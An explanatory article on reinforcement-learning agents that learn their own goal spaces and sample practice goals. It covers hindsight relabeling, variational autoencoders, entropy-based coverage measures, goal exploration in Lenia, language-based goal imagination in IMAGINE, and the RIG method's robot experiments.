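# Learned Goal Spaces and Coverage-Maximizing Goal Sampling in Reinforcement Learning

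## How agents set and pursue their own goals

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent improves its behavior by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Usually an engineer writes the reward for one task. Some agents instead pick their own practice goals, try to reach them and learn from the results, so that a user can later give them a goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, calls such agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end".

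Many of these agents also learn their goal space, the set of all goals they can represent, from their own observations, which are often camera images. The literature seems divided on whether an agent that draws its practice goals from what it has learned can aim beyond what it has seen, and whether its range of goals keeps expanding indefinitely if training rewards breadth. Colas and colleagues hold that an agent whose goals come from past observations, or from a model trained on them, can sample only within the convex hull of earlier goals (roughly, the region between them), and that this drastically limits exploration. But *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, its method eventually spreads goals evenly over all valid states, even when the agent isn't told which states are valid. Whether these two positions conflict depends on what "seen" and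 "expand" mean.

### Policies, rewards and goals

At every time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps states to actions. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. An episode is a bounded run of these steps, after which the environment resets to a starting state. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A value function estimates this return. The form used here, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

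Many algorithms store each transition (a state, the action taken, and the next state) in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. An algorithm is off-policy if it can learn from transitions that a different policy produced, such as an older version of the current one.

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the goal g is an additional input. The policy picks actions given both the state s and g, the value function becomes Q(s, a, g), and the reward depends on whether the agent has achieved g. Colas and colleagues trace the idea to Kaelbling in 1993, and its neural-network form to the universal value function approximators of Schaul and colleagues in 2015, in which one network served all goals and generalized well to new ones. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact representation paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved the goal. The representation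 can be a position, an image, a learned vector or a sentence, and *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) still lists a similar range.

Practice then runs in a loop. After each reset, the goal sampler draws a goal, the policy pursues it for one episode, and the transitions go into the replay buffer. The training process updates the policy and, in more ambitious systems, the goal space and the goal sampler too. The sampler and the policy are worth distinguishing because either can limit learning even when the other works well, as when the sampler keeps proposing the same goal or the policy ignores the goals it is given.

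### Learning from missed goals

If an agent is rewarded only when it succeeds, it has nothing to learn from until its first success. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with goal relabeling, which it illustrates with a hockey shot. The puck misses to the right of the net, but the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The algorithm stores each transition with its original goal and again with a goal the agent did reach in that episode, recomputing the reward for the new goal. Relabeling is valid because the goal influences the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them, and because an off-policy algorithm can learn from actions chosen in pursuit of a different goal.

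The simplest test of relabeling uses a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, every episode draws a random starting string and a random target, and the reward is −1 at each step until the two match. At 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so in practice a standard algorithm only ever receives a reward of −1. A deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates Q) solved the task up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 bits with it. In simulated robot-arm tasks of pushing, sliding and lifting objects, the base algorithm solved none of the three without relabeling and all three almost perfectly with it. The best substitute goals were states that the agent reached later in the same episode, and the worst were random states from the whole of training.

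The 50-bit experiment has about 10^15 possible targets, and training can visit only a tiny fraction of them, so nearly every target that the trained agent reaches is new to it. This shows that a policy can generalize to goals outside the visited set, the states the agent has encountered so far. But the environment drew the targets from a goal space that the researchers had written down, so the agent never had to come up with an unseen string itself. An agent that learns its goals from observations has no such predefined space, and proposing an unfamiliar goal is as difficult for it as reaching one.

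Relabeling does not propose goals for the agent to pursue. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes the hindsight method as still the most common form of relabeling, and says it assumes a binary reward for each goal and a known function that maps any state to the goal it achieves. The substitute goals are therefore states that the agent has already reached. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) adds that the probability of reaching a task goal by chance falls exponentially with its distance from the start, so an agent that relies on hindsight alone learns only from its failures. Some of this difficulty appeared in the original experiments, where Andrychowicz and colleagues at first had to start half the training episodes for the lifting task with the box already in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary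 if some goals were on the table and others in the air, because the easier goals prepared the agent for the harder ones.

### Compressing images into goals

A robot that uses camera images as goals needs a way to generate plausible ones, and several methods use a variational autoencoder for this. Randomly chosen pixel values almost always produce noise, and as Pong and colleagues point out, the agent does not know at the start which images its environment can produce.

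An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an observation into a short vector, its code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the observation from the code. The codes live in the latent space. In the variational version, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, the encoder returns a small cloud of possible codes for each observation, described by a mean and a spread in each dimension. Training maximizes

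L = E[log p(x | z)] − β · D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where x is the observation, z a code drawn from the cloud q(z | x), and p(z) the prior, a fixed bell-shaped distribution centered on zero. The expectation measures reconstruction, and it is high when the decoder, given z, assigns high probability to the original x. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and it penalizes clouds that stray from the prior. Kingma and Welling's objective has β equal to 1. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, the paper that introduced the method known as RIG, treat β as an adjustable weight between the two terms.

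In one dimension, the penalty for a cloud with mean μ and standard deviation σ is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Moving the mean to 2 while keeping σ at 1 raises the penalty to 2, and shrinking σ to 0.1 with the mean at zero raises it to about 1.8. This discourages the encoder from scattering its codes widely or reducing each image to an isolated point. The clouds crowd around zero and overlap, so a random draw from the prior tends to land near the codes of real observations and decode into something that resembles them. An agent can therefore sample a goal by drawing a vector from the prior and treating it as the code of a state to reach.

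Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the codes never fit the prior exactly. They also note that as the policy improves, it may enter states the encoder was not trained on, and the codes for those states are arbitrary. To address this, they keep training the encoder on new observations as they come in.

### Measuring breadth and control

State coverage, how widely and evenly an agent's visits spread over states, needs a number. The usual one is entropy. For a distribution with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ it is

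H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

measured in bits. Take a robot facing a door that can be closed, ajar, half open or wide open. If the door is closed in 97% of the robot's observations and in each other position 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. At 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% it is about 1.36 bits. At 25% each it is 2 bits, and no distribution over four positions can do better, since the maximum for n outcomes is log₂ n and only the uniform distribution attains it.

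High entropy does not make an agent useful. A robot that swings the door at random covers all four positions and obeys no instruction. Pong and colleagues therefore start from the mutual information between the goal G and the state S in which the episode ends, a quantity that measures how much knowing one reveals about the other:

I(S;G) = H(S) − H(S|G) = H(G) − H(G|S).

H(S) is high when the agent ends up in many different states. H(S|G) is the uncertainty about where it will end up once one knows the goal, and it is low when the agent does as told. On the right-hand side, H(G) is high when the goals are diverse, while H(G|S) is low when an observer who sees only the final state could say which goal the agent had been pursuing. Four imaginary robots at the door show why it takes both terms (values in bits):

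| Robot | H(S) | H(S\|G) | H(G) | H(G\|S) | I(S;G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws all four goals equally and reaches each | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Draws all four goals equally, never touches the door | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Draws all four goals equally, swings the door at random | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always draws "closed" and keeps the door closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two sides of the identity are equal for any agent, but they suggest different ways to train one. Raising H(S) directly is generally intractable because the distribution of final states depends on the policy and the environment's dynamics. The right-hand side splits the problem in two. Ordinary goal-conditioned training lowers H(G|S), and the goal sampler controls H(G), which Pong and colleagues argue a number of earlier methods ignored. The bottom row of the table shows the extreme case of ignoring H(G), a robot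 that never fails at a goal but has learned nothing about opening doors.

### What the robot can represent, has visited and could reach

The door example also helps distinguish three sets that discussions of "known" and "unknown" goals tend to confuse. Suppose the robot has a camera and a latent space learned from its images. So far it has seen the door closed and, after accidentally knocking it a few times, slightly open.

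The robot can represent every point in the latent space. Some points decode to the closed door, some perhaps to a half-open door, and others to a smear or an arm passing through the wood. The robot has visited far fewer states, only the closed and slightly open door. The reachable set contains every state that some policy could bring about from the starting position within the time allowed. Here, that includes every angle up to the stop on the hinge, even those this robot hasn't yet learned to produce.

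Every visited state is reachable, but the sets of representable, reachable and visited states need not otherwise contain one another. For example, the arm passing through the door is representable but unreachable. An encoder trained only on closed doors may have no sensible code for a wide-open door, even though that state is reachable. A half-open door may be representable and reachable but not yet visited, and such states matter most for an agent meant to pursue goals beyond its experience.

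In *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) similarly distinguish expressible goals from valid ones, which some policy has a non-zero probability of achieving. They also grade each goal by its feasibility, the probability that the current agent achieves it. Unlike validity, feasibility changes as the agent learns. In their test environments, only a small part of the expressible goals are valid. One environment rewards the agent for bringing a goal color to the center of its view. To produce a green that is nowhere in the room, the agent may have to carry a yellow object to a blue one and look at the boundary between them. That green is expressible and valid from the start, even though the agent cannot see it in the room until it has made it.

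### Ways in which a goal distribution can expand

"Expansion" needs the same care, since at least three different changes go by that name.

The mildest approach is reweighting, in which the goal sampler puts more probability on states that the agent has visited only rarely. In the door-opening simulations of Pong and colleagues, a model trained on the agent's experience without reweighting generated only goals in which the door was closed. With reweighting, which is the core of Skew-Fit, the goals included a variety of door angles. In the four-position example, reweighting raises the entropy of the goal distribution from 0.24 bits towards 2. This can change behavior a great deal, because the robot now practices opening the door, but reweighting by itself adds no new states to those the agent already knows.

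Adding a new state goes further because it expands the distribution's support, which is the set of states or goals with non-zero probability. For example, the robot might push harder than before and move the door past "wide open" until it is flat against the wall. With five positions instead of four, the maximum entropy rises from 2 bits to about 2.32. The robot can reach a new state by accident, through a clumsy or noisy policy, or the sampler can propose the state before the robot has seen it. One variant in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) uses a crude form of the second method. It trains a generative network on every goal attempted in the previous round and adds noise to the output, so the set of goals gradually expands. A model that interpolates can also propose unseen goals, since a vector halfway between the codes for "ajar" and "wide open" may decode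 to a half-open door that the robot has never seen. This goal is inside the convex hull that Colas and colleagues describe, so their limit still allows some unseen goals.

The representation can also gain a dimension. Suppose there is a light switch beside the door, but the robot's goal space contains only door angles. Flipping the switch has no effect on the entropy of the robot's goals, because no goal includes the switch. Once the goal space includes it, five door positions become ten combinations and the maximum entropy rises to about 3.32 bits. Reweighting the existing goals or adding new door angles could not have added this dimension. The closest example in the survey by Colas and colleagues is IMAGINE, a system whose goals are sentences. It recombines language goals from its training into new ones outside the training distribution, and according to the survey, pursuing them improves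 both exploration and generalization. Its new goals are still combinations of old ones, however, so it could not set a goal involving a switch that no sentence had mentioned.

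## Goal exploration in learned outcome spaces

Some of the first agents to draw practice goals from a learned space came out of developmental robotics, which models robot learning on infant learning. These agents follow the intrinsically motivated goal exploration process. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) formalized this process, in which the agent picks an effect to produce, guesses a movement that would produce it, tries the movement and records the result.

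In their survey, Colas and colleagues call the original goal exploration methods population-based. These agents keep a growing collection of policies, each paired with its outcome, whereas a goal-conditioned reinforcement-learning agent trains a single policy to pursue every goal. Population-based agents have learned locomotion and tool use on real robots from relatively few trials. According to the survey, though, they often generalize poorly and cannot easily use images unless an engineer first writes code to process them. Learned goal spaces address the problem with images.

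### How one trial informs every goal

The table lists the parts of the process for a simulated task in which an arm with seven joints can move a ball.

| Part | Symbol | In the arm-and-ball task |
|---|---|---|
| Context | c | The starting positions of the arm and the ball |
| Policy parameters | θ | 21 numbers that determine the whole movement |
| Outcome | o | The ball's final position |
| Goal | τ | A desired final position |
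| Goal distribution (in this literature, "goal policy") | γ | The probabilities of choosing each position as the goal |
| Cost function | C_τ(o) | The distance from the desired to the actual position |
| Memory | H | Every (c, θ, o) so far |

The agent begins with some trials that use random parameters, because an empty memory offers nothing to build on. After that, each round starts with the agent observing the context and drawing a goal τ from γ. It then looks for the parameters with the lowest expected cost,

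θ = arg min C_τ(D̃(θ, c)),

where D̃ is a model, trained on the memory, that predicts the outcome of a movement. The agent carries out the movement and adds the result to its memory. In the simplest version a lookup does the work of the model: the agent finds the stored trial whose outcome lies nearest to the goal and repeats its parameters with some random noise.

Suppose three trials have left the ball at (0.1, 0), (−0.4, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2), and the new goal is (−0.5, 0.5). The second trial came closest, at a distance of 0.22, so the agent repeats it with noise. The ball lands at (−0.3, 0.6), which is no closer to the goal. But if the agent later draws the goal (−0.2, 0.7), it can start from a trial that came within 0.14 instead of one that came within 0.45.

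This works because the cost depends only on the goal and the recorded trial, so the agent can compute it afterwards for any goal. Forestier and colleagues make this their main assumption. Hindsight relabeling relies on it too, but a population-based agent stores each trial only once and rescores it for each new goal.

Goals can also be more elaborate than positions. Forestier and colleagues describe a wheeled robot that plays with a ball and scores each trial by

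R = α·exp(−‖d_g − d₁‖²) + β·d₂ + (1 − α − β)·exp(−d₃²),

where d₁ is how far and in which direction the ball moved, d₂ the robot's smallest distance from the walls and d₃ the energy it used. A goal consists of a desired movement d_g and the weights α and β. With α = 0 and β = 1, the robot only has to stay away from the walls. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, moving the ball correctly and saving energy count equally. A single recorded trial has a score under each of these goals, including ones the robot has yet to choose.

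The agent samples goals instead of movements because few settings of the 21 numbers bring the arm into contact with the ball, so most random movements would miss it. Sampling goals can also waste trials, since some goals may be impossible. In one of Forestier and colleagues' examples, the robot may try to move the ball by (100, 100) inside a 10-by-10 enclosure. But the attempt still produces data about other goals, so the process still works when many goals are impossible.

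In this early work, an engineer still supplied the outcome space, usually with a program that tracked the positions of objects. The engineer therefore had to decide in advance which properties of the world were worth controlling.

### A frozen space learned by watching

In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018) replaced the engineered space with one learned from images. To their knowledge, no earlier goal exploration method had done this. The method's two stages are based on an analogy with infants, who spend their first weeks watching people move things that they cannot yet move themselves.

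In the first stage, the agent watches 10,000 scenes in which an object appears in different places through no action of its own. A representation learner compresses the images into codes o₁, …, oₙ. A kernel density estimator, a standard statistical tool, then turns the codes into a smooth distribution,

f(o) = (1/n) Σ K(o − oᵢ),

where K is a Gaussian bump. Drawing a goal from f amounts to picking one of the watched scenes at random and shifting its code a little. Learning of the space then stops, and both the encoder and f stay frozen for the second stage. There the agent runs ordinary goal exploration, with f as the goal distribution and the distance between codes as the cost.

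Péré and colleagues tried this on the ball task and on a variant with an arrow, where the object's orientation matters as well as its position. After 100 random trials the agent ran 5,000 more, most of them aimed at goals. It saw the end of each trial as a 70-by-70-pixel image of the object, without the arm. The researchers compared five learners:

- a plain autoencoder
- a variational autoencoder
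- a variational autoencoder with radial flow, which allows codes to follow less regular distributions and should in principle suit periodic quantities such as angles
- Isomap, which tries to preserve distances measured along the curved surface on which the data lie
- principal component analysis, a linear method that keeps the directions in which the images vary most

One baseline ran the same algorithm with the object's true coordinates as its outcome space, and the other drew random movement parameters without setting goals.

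To measure breadth, the researchers divided each dimension of the true outcome space into 30 bins and compared the distribution of outcomes the agent had produced, E, with a uniform distribution over the physically possible ones, A. Their measure, KL-coverage, is

KLC = Σ E(i) log (E(i) / A(i)).

Lower KLC values are better, and zero means perfectly even coverage. When A is uniform over m bins, KLC equals log m minus the entropy of E. For a door with four possible positions, a robot that leaves it closed 97% of the time scores about 1.76 bits. Trials in which the arm misses the ball also raise KLC, because they all fall in the bin where the ball started. Only the experimenters can compute KLC, because the agent has no information about which outcomes are possible.

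On both tasks, every learned space except the one with radial flow matched or beat the true coordinates in speed and final coverage, and did much better than random parameters. These results are averages over only five runs per method. In single example runs on the ball task, the agent with a variational autoencoder moved the ball in about 2,400 trials, compared with about 1,600 for the agent with the true coordinates.

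Péré and colleagues argue that a learned description of the ball's position served better as a goal space than the position itself because more of the sampled goals fell outside the feasible region, which pushes the hull of known outcomes outward. The observed scenes placed the ball anywhere in a square with sides of length 2, but the arm can reach only the disk of radius 1 inside it, so the agent could not produce about 21% of the scenes. The latent spaces in the main comparison had ten dimensions, where a still larger share of sampled goals is infeasible. With only two dimensions on the ball task, the variational autoencoder and principal component analysis did worse, the plain autoencoder did about the same and Isomap improved slightly. In most of the example runs, agents with ten dimensions also produced outcomes closer to the edge of the disk. The density estimate probably contributes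 too, because the scaling factor for its kernels rises from about 0.22 in two dimensions to about 0.52 in ten.

At the start of the second stage, the agent has observed the ball in thousands of places but has not moved it to any of them. Its goals stay close to the scenes it has observed, but they extend far beyond the outcomes it has produced, and some are impossible for it to reach. This range of goals depends on a varied set of scenes that the agent did not produce itself. In the experiments, a program generated them by placing the object uniformly at random, which already provides the even coverage that exploration is meant to achieve. The results are good evidence that learned coordinates can replace hand-built ones when suitable images are available, but they don't show how an agent might collect such images itself.

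### Separating the things an agent can move

Goals that specify the positions of several objects can mislead an agent that cannot control all of them. *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer, 2018) added a second ball that the arm cannot touch and that drifts at random. Suppose a goal specifies both balls' positions, and the agent has stored two trials. The first trial left the first ball exactly on target but the drifting ball far away. The second left the first ball some distance off, while the drifting ball happened to be in the right place. The second trial may count as the better match, and the agent then repeats a movement that only appeared to succeed by luck.

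The researchers' remedy depends on a disentangled representation, in which each latent variable responds to only one property of the scene. They trained a variational autoencoder with an adjusted penalty weight (a β-VAE) and used an ordinary one as the entangled comparison. They then divided the latent variables into small groups called modules. The agent first chooses a module and then a goal within it, and the cost function is computed only from the latent variables in that module. In 90% of choices, the probability of choosing a module depends on how much the agent has recently improved at goals in that module. In the remaining 10%, the agent chooses a module at random.

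As before, the training images showed both balls in uniformly random positions and the encoder stayed frozen. Over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes, the researchers counted how many cells of a 900-cell grid the movable ball reached. The arm can reach about 80% of these cells. Every method that used goals did much better than choosing parameters at random, and disentangled spaces did better than entangled ones. An agent with modules and a disentangled space explored as well as one given the true positions of the two balls. In an entangled space, modules made exploration worse, because each module held only part of the information about the ball's position.

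The agent with the disentangled representation came to focus on the modules that encoded the movable ball, without being told which ball it could move. Its goal distribution shifted towards the features it could control, and this was enough to spread the ball over more of the reachable area, even though the goal space gained no new goals or dimensions. The gain depends on the representation separating the balls, which was easier here because the images showed balls placed independently.

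### Relearning the space during exploration

For many systems, no one can supply suitable images in advance because no one knows what the system can do. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer, 2019) studies one such system, Lenia, a continuous version of Conway's Game of Life. Its grid has 256 by 256 cells, each with a value between 0 and 1 that changes according to the values around it. Some starting patterns die out or spread over the whole grid, while others settle into compact shapes that resemble microscopic animals. The "policy parameters" here are the starting pattern and seven settings of the update rule, and the outcome is the image after 200 steps.

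Reinke and colleagues argue that a goal space trained in advance limits the discovery of patterns unlike those in its training set. Their agent instead starts with an untrained variational autoencoder and retrains it at regular intervals on the patterns it has found. Half of each training batch comes from the most recent interval, so new patterns influence the encoder even while they are few. After each retraining, the agent recomputes the codes of all stored patterns, because the new encoder maps patterns to codes differently. It samples goals uniformly from −3 to 3 in every latent dimension, which places a larger share of them far from the center than sampling from the prior would.

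Reinke and colleagues compared this agent with agents that used five hand-defined features, an encoder with random weights, or an encoder pretrained on 558 patterns, half of them animals that a human expert had identified. Another baseline set no goals. They ran each method ten times, with 5,000 trials per run, the first 1,000 of them random. To score diversity, they divided a 13-dimensional description of the patterns into bins and counted how many bins each agent had reached. There are about 97 billion bins, so the count measures how many distinct kinds of pattern an agent found, but not what fraction of the possible kinds it found.

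The learned spaces led to more diverse patterns overall than the hand-defined features, and to more diverse animals in particular. For patterns that spread across the grid, the two did equally well. Using an encoder with random weights was no better than exploring without goals. The learned spaces probably increased the diversity of animals more because variational autoencoders capture overall shape better than fine detail, and animals differ mainly in shape while spreading patterns differ in texture. These results call for some caution because the 13-dimensional measure of diversity itself came partly from a variational autoencoder, though that autoencoder was trained on a far larger set of 42,500 patterns and combined with the hand-defined features.

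The agent with the relearned space found as much as the agent with the pretrained, frozen space, but no more. This shows that an agent can do without the expert's collection of patterns, which matters in practice, but it does not confirm the argument that a frozen space limits discovery.

Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) found a possible reason a year later in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*. They measured how the features of a single variational autoencoder change while an agent keeps retraining it on its discoveries in Lenia. The features stopped changing after two rounds of training, or 200 patterns, and the network encoded later patterns using the features it had learned from the early ones. Retraining therefore extends the goal space less than one might expect, because the number of latent dimensions is fixed from the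 start and what they represent is settled soon afterwards.

### Adding new latent dimensions

Etcheverry and colleagues also tested how a fixed description limits exploration. They ran goal exploration in five eight-dimensional spaces, three hand-defined and two learned, and scored each agent's discoveries in both hand-defined and learned spaces. Each agent did well in its own space and poorly in the others. One space measured the frequencies in an image and was meant to capture general texture, but the agent that used it found vertical stripes of every frequency and few other patterns.

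HOLMES lets the goal space grow. It starts with one variational autoencoder. Once that network has trained for enough steps on enough patterns and its reconstructions stop improving, the algorithm freezes it and sorts its patterns into two clusters. Each cluster gets a new autoencoder with its own latent dimensions. Connections from the old network let the new ones reuse its features, so the new dimensions can encode what those features leave out. The boundary between the clusters stays fixed and determines which of the two autoencoders receives each later pattern. The new networks can split in the same way, which produces a tree.

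To set a goal, the agent picks one of the tree's leaf networks and draws a point from the smallest box that contains all the codes reached there so far. The box also includes areas where no codes have been reached, so some goals lie in unexplored regions. The agent then finds the stored trial with the nearest code and varies that trial's parameters, as in the simpler methods.

After 11 splits the tree had 23 networks, with less total capacity than the single large network used for comparison. Different networks learned very different features. The agent with the single network found many kinds of compact pattern but few kinds of spreading pattern, whereas HOLMES found more of both than random exploration did. A simulated user could steer HOLMES further by scoring the leaves of the tree after each split, which took about six clicks each time. When the search continued for another 10,000 trials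 without adding networks, it found compact patterns that emit other patterns. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had seen these in two-dimensional Lenia.

In this case the goal space gains dimensions, and the agent can aim at differences that its earlier goals could not express. But a new network appears only after the agent has collected enough patterns that the old one represents poorly, so the first pattern of a new type still has to come from noise or from a goal aimed at something else. The researchers also stopped the growth themselves after the 11th split, and they acknowledge that a binary tree with frozen boundaries is rigid.

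Not all later work on Lenia and its variants uses learned goals. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) returns to a hand-defined space in which each goal is a position on the grid. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) keeps a learned latent space but uses it to select parents for an evolutionary algorithm, based on how much they add to diversity. Reinke and colleagues regard such algorithms as a special kind of goal exploration. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) searches for diverse ecosystems in a variant of Lenia and cites successful uses of goal exploration in physical and chemical systems. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (2026) turns to autotelic reinforcement learning and aims both to discover what self-organizing systems can do and to control them.

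### Recombining sentences into new goals

An agent that has made an animal grow and has picked up a plant might set itself the goal of making the plant grow. In a latent space of images, the point for a growing plant may have no obvious relation to the points for outcomes the agent has already reached. In language, the agent can describe the new goal by replacing "animal" with "plant". Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) built the IMAGINE system on this idea in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*.

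The agent is a hand in a two-dimensional scene with three objects, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cacti and sofas. It can move, grasp things, and make living things grow by bringing them water or, for animals, food. At the end of each episode, a scripted partner in the role of a caregiver describes in simple sentences what the agent has achieved, and each new sentence becomes a goal the agent can set itself later. The grammar allows 256 achievable goals. The partner never mentions some of them, but every word in the sentences for those goals also occurs in sentences it does use.

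To invent goals, the agent looks for pairs of sentences that differ in one word. If it has heard "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, and from "grasp green tree" it forms "grow green tree". It then draws half its goals from sentences it has heard and half from those it has invented. Some invented goals are meaningless and others, such as "grow red lamp", are impossible. An agent pursuing that goal may still carry water to the lamp, which the researchers count as exploration.

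The agent has no examples of success for a goal it invents, so it must also judge for itself whether it has achieved the goal. It trains a reward network on the partner's descriptions, counting the sentences the partner used about a scene as achieved and other known sentences as not achieved. The network must then generalize from goals such as growing animals and grasping plants to growing plants. To help it generalize, Colas and colleagues process every object with the same shared network, so what the agent learns about one object carries over to others. If the reward network misjudges an unfamiliar sentence, the agent will practice the wrong behavior without noticing. The partner also helps by setting up the scene with the objects a goal requires before the agent starts.

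This lets the agent sample goals for outcomes it has neither produced nor watched. With the latent spaces above, it can do so only near outcomes they already contain. However, the agent cannot add words to its vocabulary or make sentences longer on its own, so it can invent only a finite number of goals until the partner uses a new word or a longer sentence.

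## Sampling imagined goals from an image model: RIG

Reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG; Nair et al., 2018) also draws its goals from a learned image space, but unlike the agents of Péré and colleagues, it trains a single goal-conditioned policy. The robot receives only camera images, without object positions or a reward from the environment, so a variational autoencoder supplies the policy's input, the practice goals and the reward.

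The goals come from the autoencoder, so their range depends on the images it was trained on. Published accounts disagree about where those images came from, and their source affects what one can conclude about exploration from RIG's results.

### From camera images to practice goals

RIG first collects images by having a robot act at random, though Nair and colleagues note that any other exploration method would also work. They train a β-VAE on these images with β set to 5, having found that values between about 1 and 10 worked. After training, RIG uses only the mean of the encoder's distribution for each image as that image's code, z = e(s).

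Because the codes never quite fit the autoencoder's prior, RIG calculates the mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ of the codes in each latent dimension and draws goals from a Gaussian with those values,

z_g ~ N(m, diag(s₁², …, s_d²)),

known as the fitted prior. This Gaussian is diagonal, which means that it treats the latent dimensions as independent, and it can therefore produce goals that correspond to no image. Suppose half the codes lie near (1, 1) and the other half near (−1, −1). Both means are 0 and both standard deviations are about 1, so a goal near (1, −1) is as likely as one near (1, 1), although no training image has such a code.

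Practice then runs in episodes:

1. The goal sampler draws a latent goal z_g from the fitted prior.
2. At each time step, the policy receives z_g and the code of the current image and picks an action, to which RIG adds some noise.
3. The transition goes into the replay buffer together with z_g.
4. RIG takes random transitions from the buffer, gives half of them a new goal from the fitted prior, recomputes their rewards and updates the value function and the policy.
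5. After the episode, RIG stores its transitions again, this time with the codes of later images from the same episode as goals.
6. At regular intervals, RIG fine-tunes the autoencoder on a mixture of the original images and those from practice.

The updates use TD3, an off-policy algorithm suited to continuous actions such as the velocity of a robot's hand. An "imagined" goal remains a vector, since neither the policy nor the reward requires an image of it. After training, a user can photograph the desired outcome, and the encoder turns the photograph into z_g.

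### Distance between codes as a reward

Pixels are a poor basis for a reward. If a puck on a plain table is far enough from its target that the two images of it don't overlap, the pixel difference is the same at 10 centimeters as at 50, so the robot gets no credit for moving the puck closer. RIG measures distance between codes instead:

r(s, g) = −‖z − z_g‖_A = −√((z − z_g)ᵀ A (z − z_g)),

where z is the code of the current image and the matrix A sets how much each latent dimension counts.

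One choice of A gives the reward a probabilistic meaning. If the encoder's cloud for the current image has standard deviations σ₁, …, σ_d and A has the values 1/σᵢ² on its diagonal, the log probability that the cloud assigns to the goal's code is

log q(z_g | s) = −½ ‖z − z_g‖²_A − Σ ln σᵢ − (d/2) ln 2π.

As long as the standard deviations stay the same, a smaller distance means a higher probability. The robot therefore gets the most reward in states whose images could plausibly have produced the goal's code. An ordinary autoencoder doesn't encode an image as a probability distribution, so its distances can't be interpreted this way.

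Nair and colleagues got better results by setting A to the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary straight-line distance. They suspect that small standard deviations made the weighted version's rewards extremely large. For example, the straight-line distance between a code of (0.2, 1.0) and a goal of (0.5, 0.6) is 0.5. With standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, the weighted distance is about 3.1, and if the first standard deviation shrinks to 0.01, it rises to about 30 even though the code and goal are unchanged. On the puck-pushing task, the straight-line reward clearly beat the weighted one and led to faster learning than pixel differences. The straight-line reward still depends on the encoder placing similar situations close together, which it may fail to do.

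### Relabeling with goals from the prior

RIG mixes equal numbers of later states from the same episode and goals from the fitted prior, so the policy also learns about goals unrelated to that episode.

Nair and colleagues compared this mixture with relabeling from the prior alone, relabeling from later states alone, and no relabeling. The mixture did best on the pushing task and matched or beat the alternatives on the other simulated tasks. They also report that the prior alone beat later states alone. This last result is less certain because two conference reviewers pointed out that the plot in the submitted version showed the opposite order, and asked whether it was mislabeled.

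A separate experiment tested the mixture without images, on standard robot-arm tasks with known object positions. Half the substitute goals came from later states and half from a uniform draw over the environment's own goal space. With a reward only for success, this mixture did best on all three tasks. It also did reasonably well with a distance-based reward, the kind RIG uses, while hindsight relabeling alone often failed with that reward. Because the researchers supplied the goal space, the experiment supports the mixture as a way to train a policy but does not show that a learned prior can adequately replace the true goal space.

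### Reaching and pushing in simulation and on a real robot

The simulated experiments used a robot arm with seven joints, whose hand moved in a rectangle parallel to a table. The robot had to move its hand to a target, push a puck to a target, or push two pucks. Nair and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 100 images for the reaching task and 10,000 for each of the others, and ran each method five times. They compared RIG with four alternatives:

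- hindsight experience replay applied directly to images, with pixel difference as the reward
- a method by Lange and Riedmiller that uses an ordinary autoencoder
- a deep spatial autoencoder, originally designed for reaching a single goal image
- an "oracle" that received the true positions of the hand and pucks, both as input and for computing rewards

RIG clearly outperformed the first three and came close to the oracle. With two pucks it did better than the oracle, probably because the position-based reward has local optima, where any small change lowers the reward and the policy gets stuck. A policy trained with two pucks also lost no accuracy in tests where zero, one or two pucks appeared. This is an advantage of image goals, since a list of positions would change length with the number of pucks.

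RIG learned to reach targets with a real robot arm from 10,000 samples, about an hour of interaction, and to push a puck from about 25,000. Over 15 test runs, the puck ended up 4.5 ± 2.5 cm from its target with RIG and 14.9 ± 5.4 cm with hindsight experience replay (mean and standard deviation).

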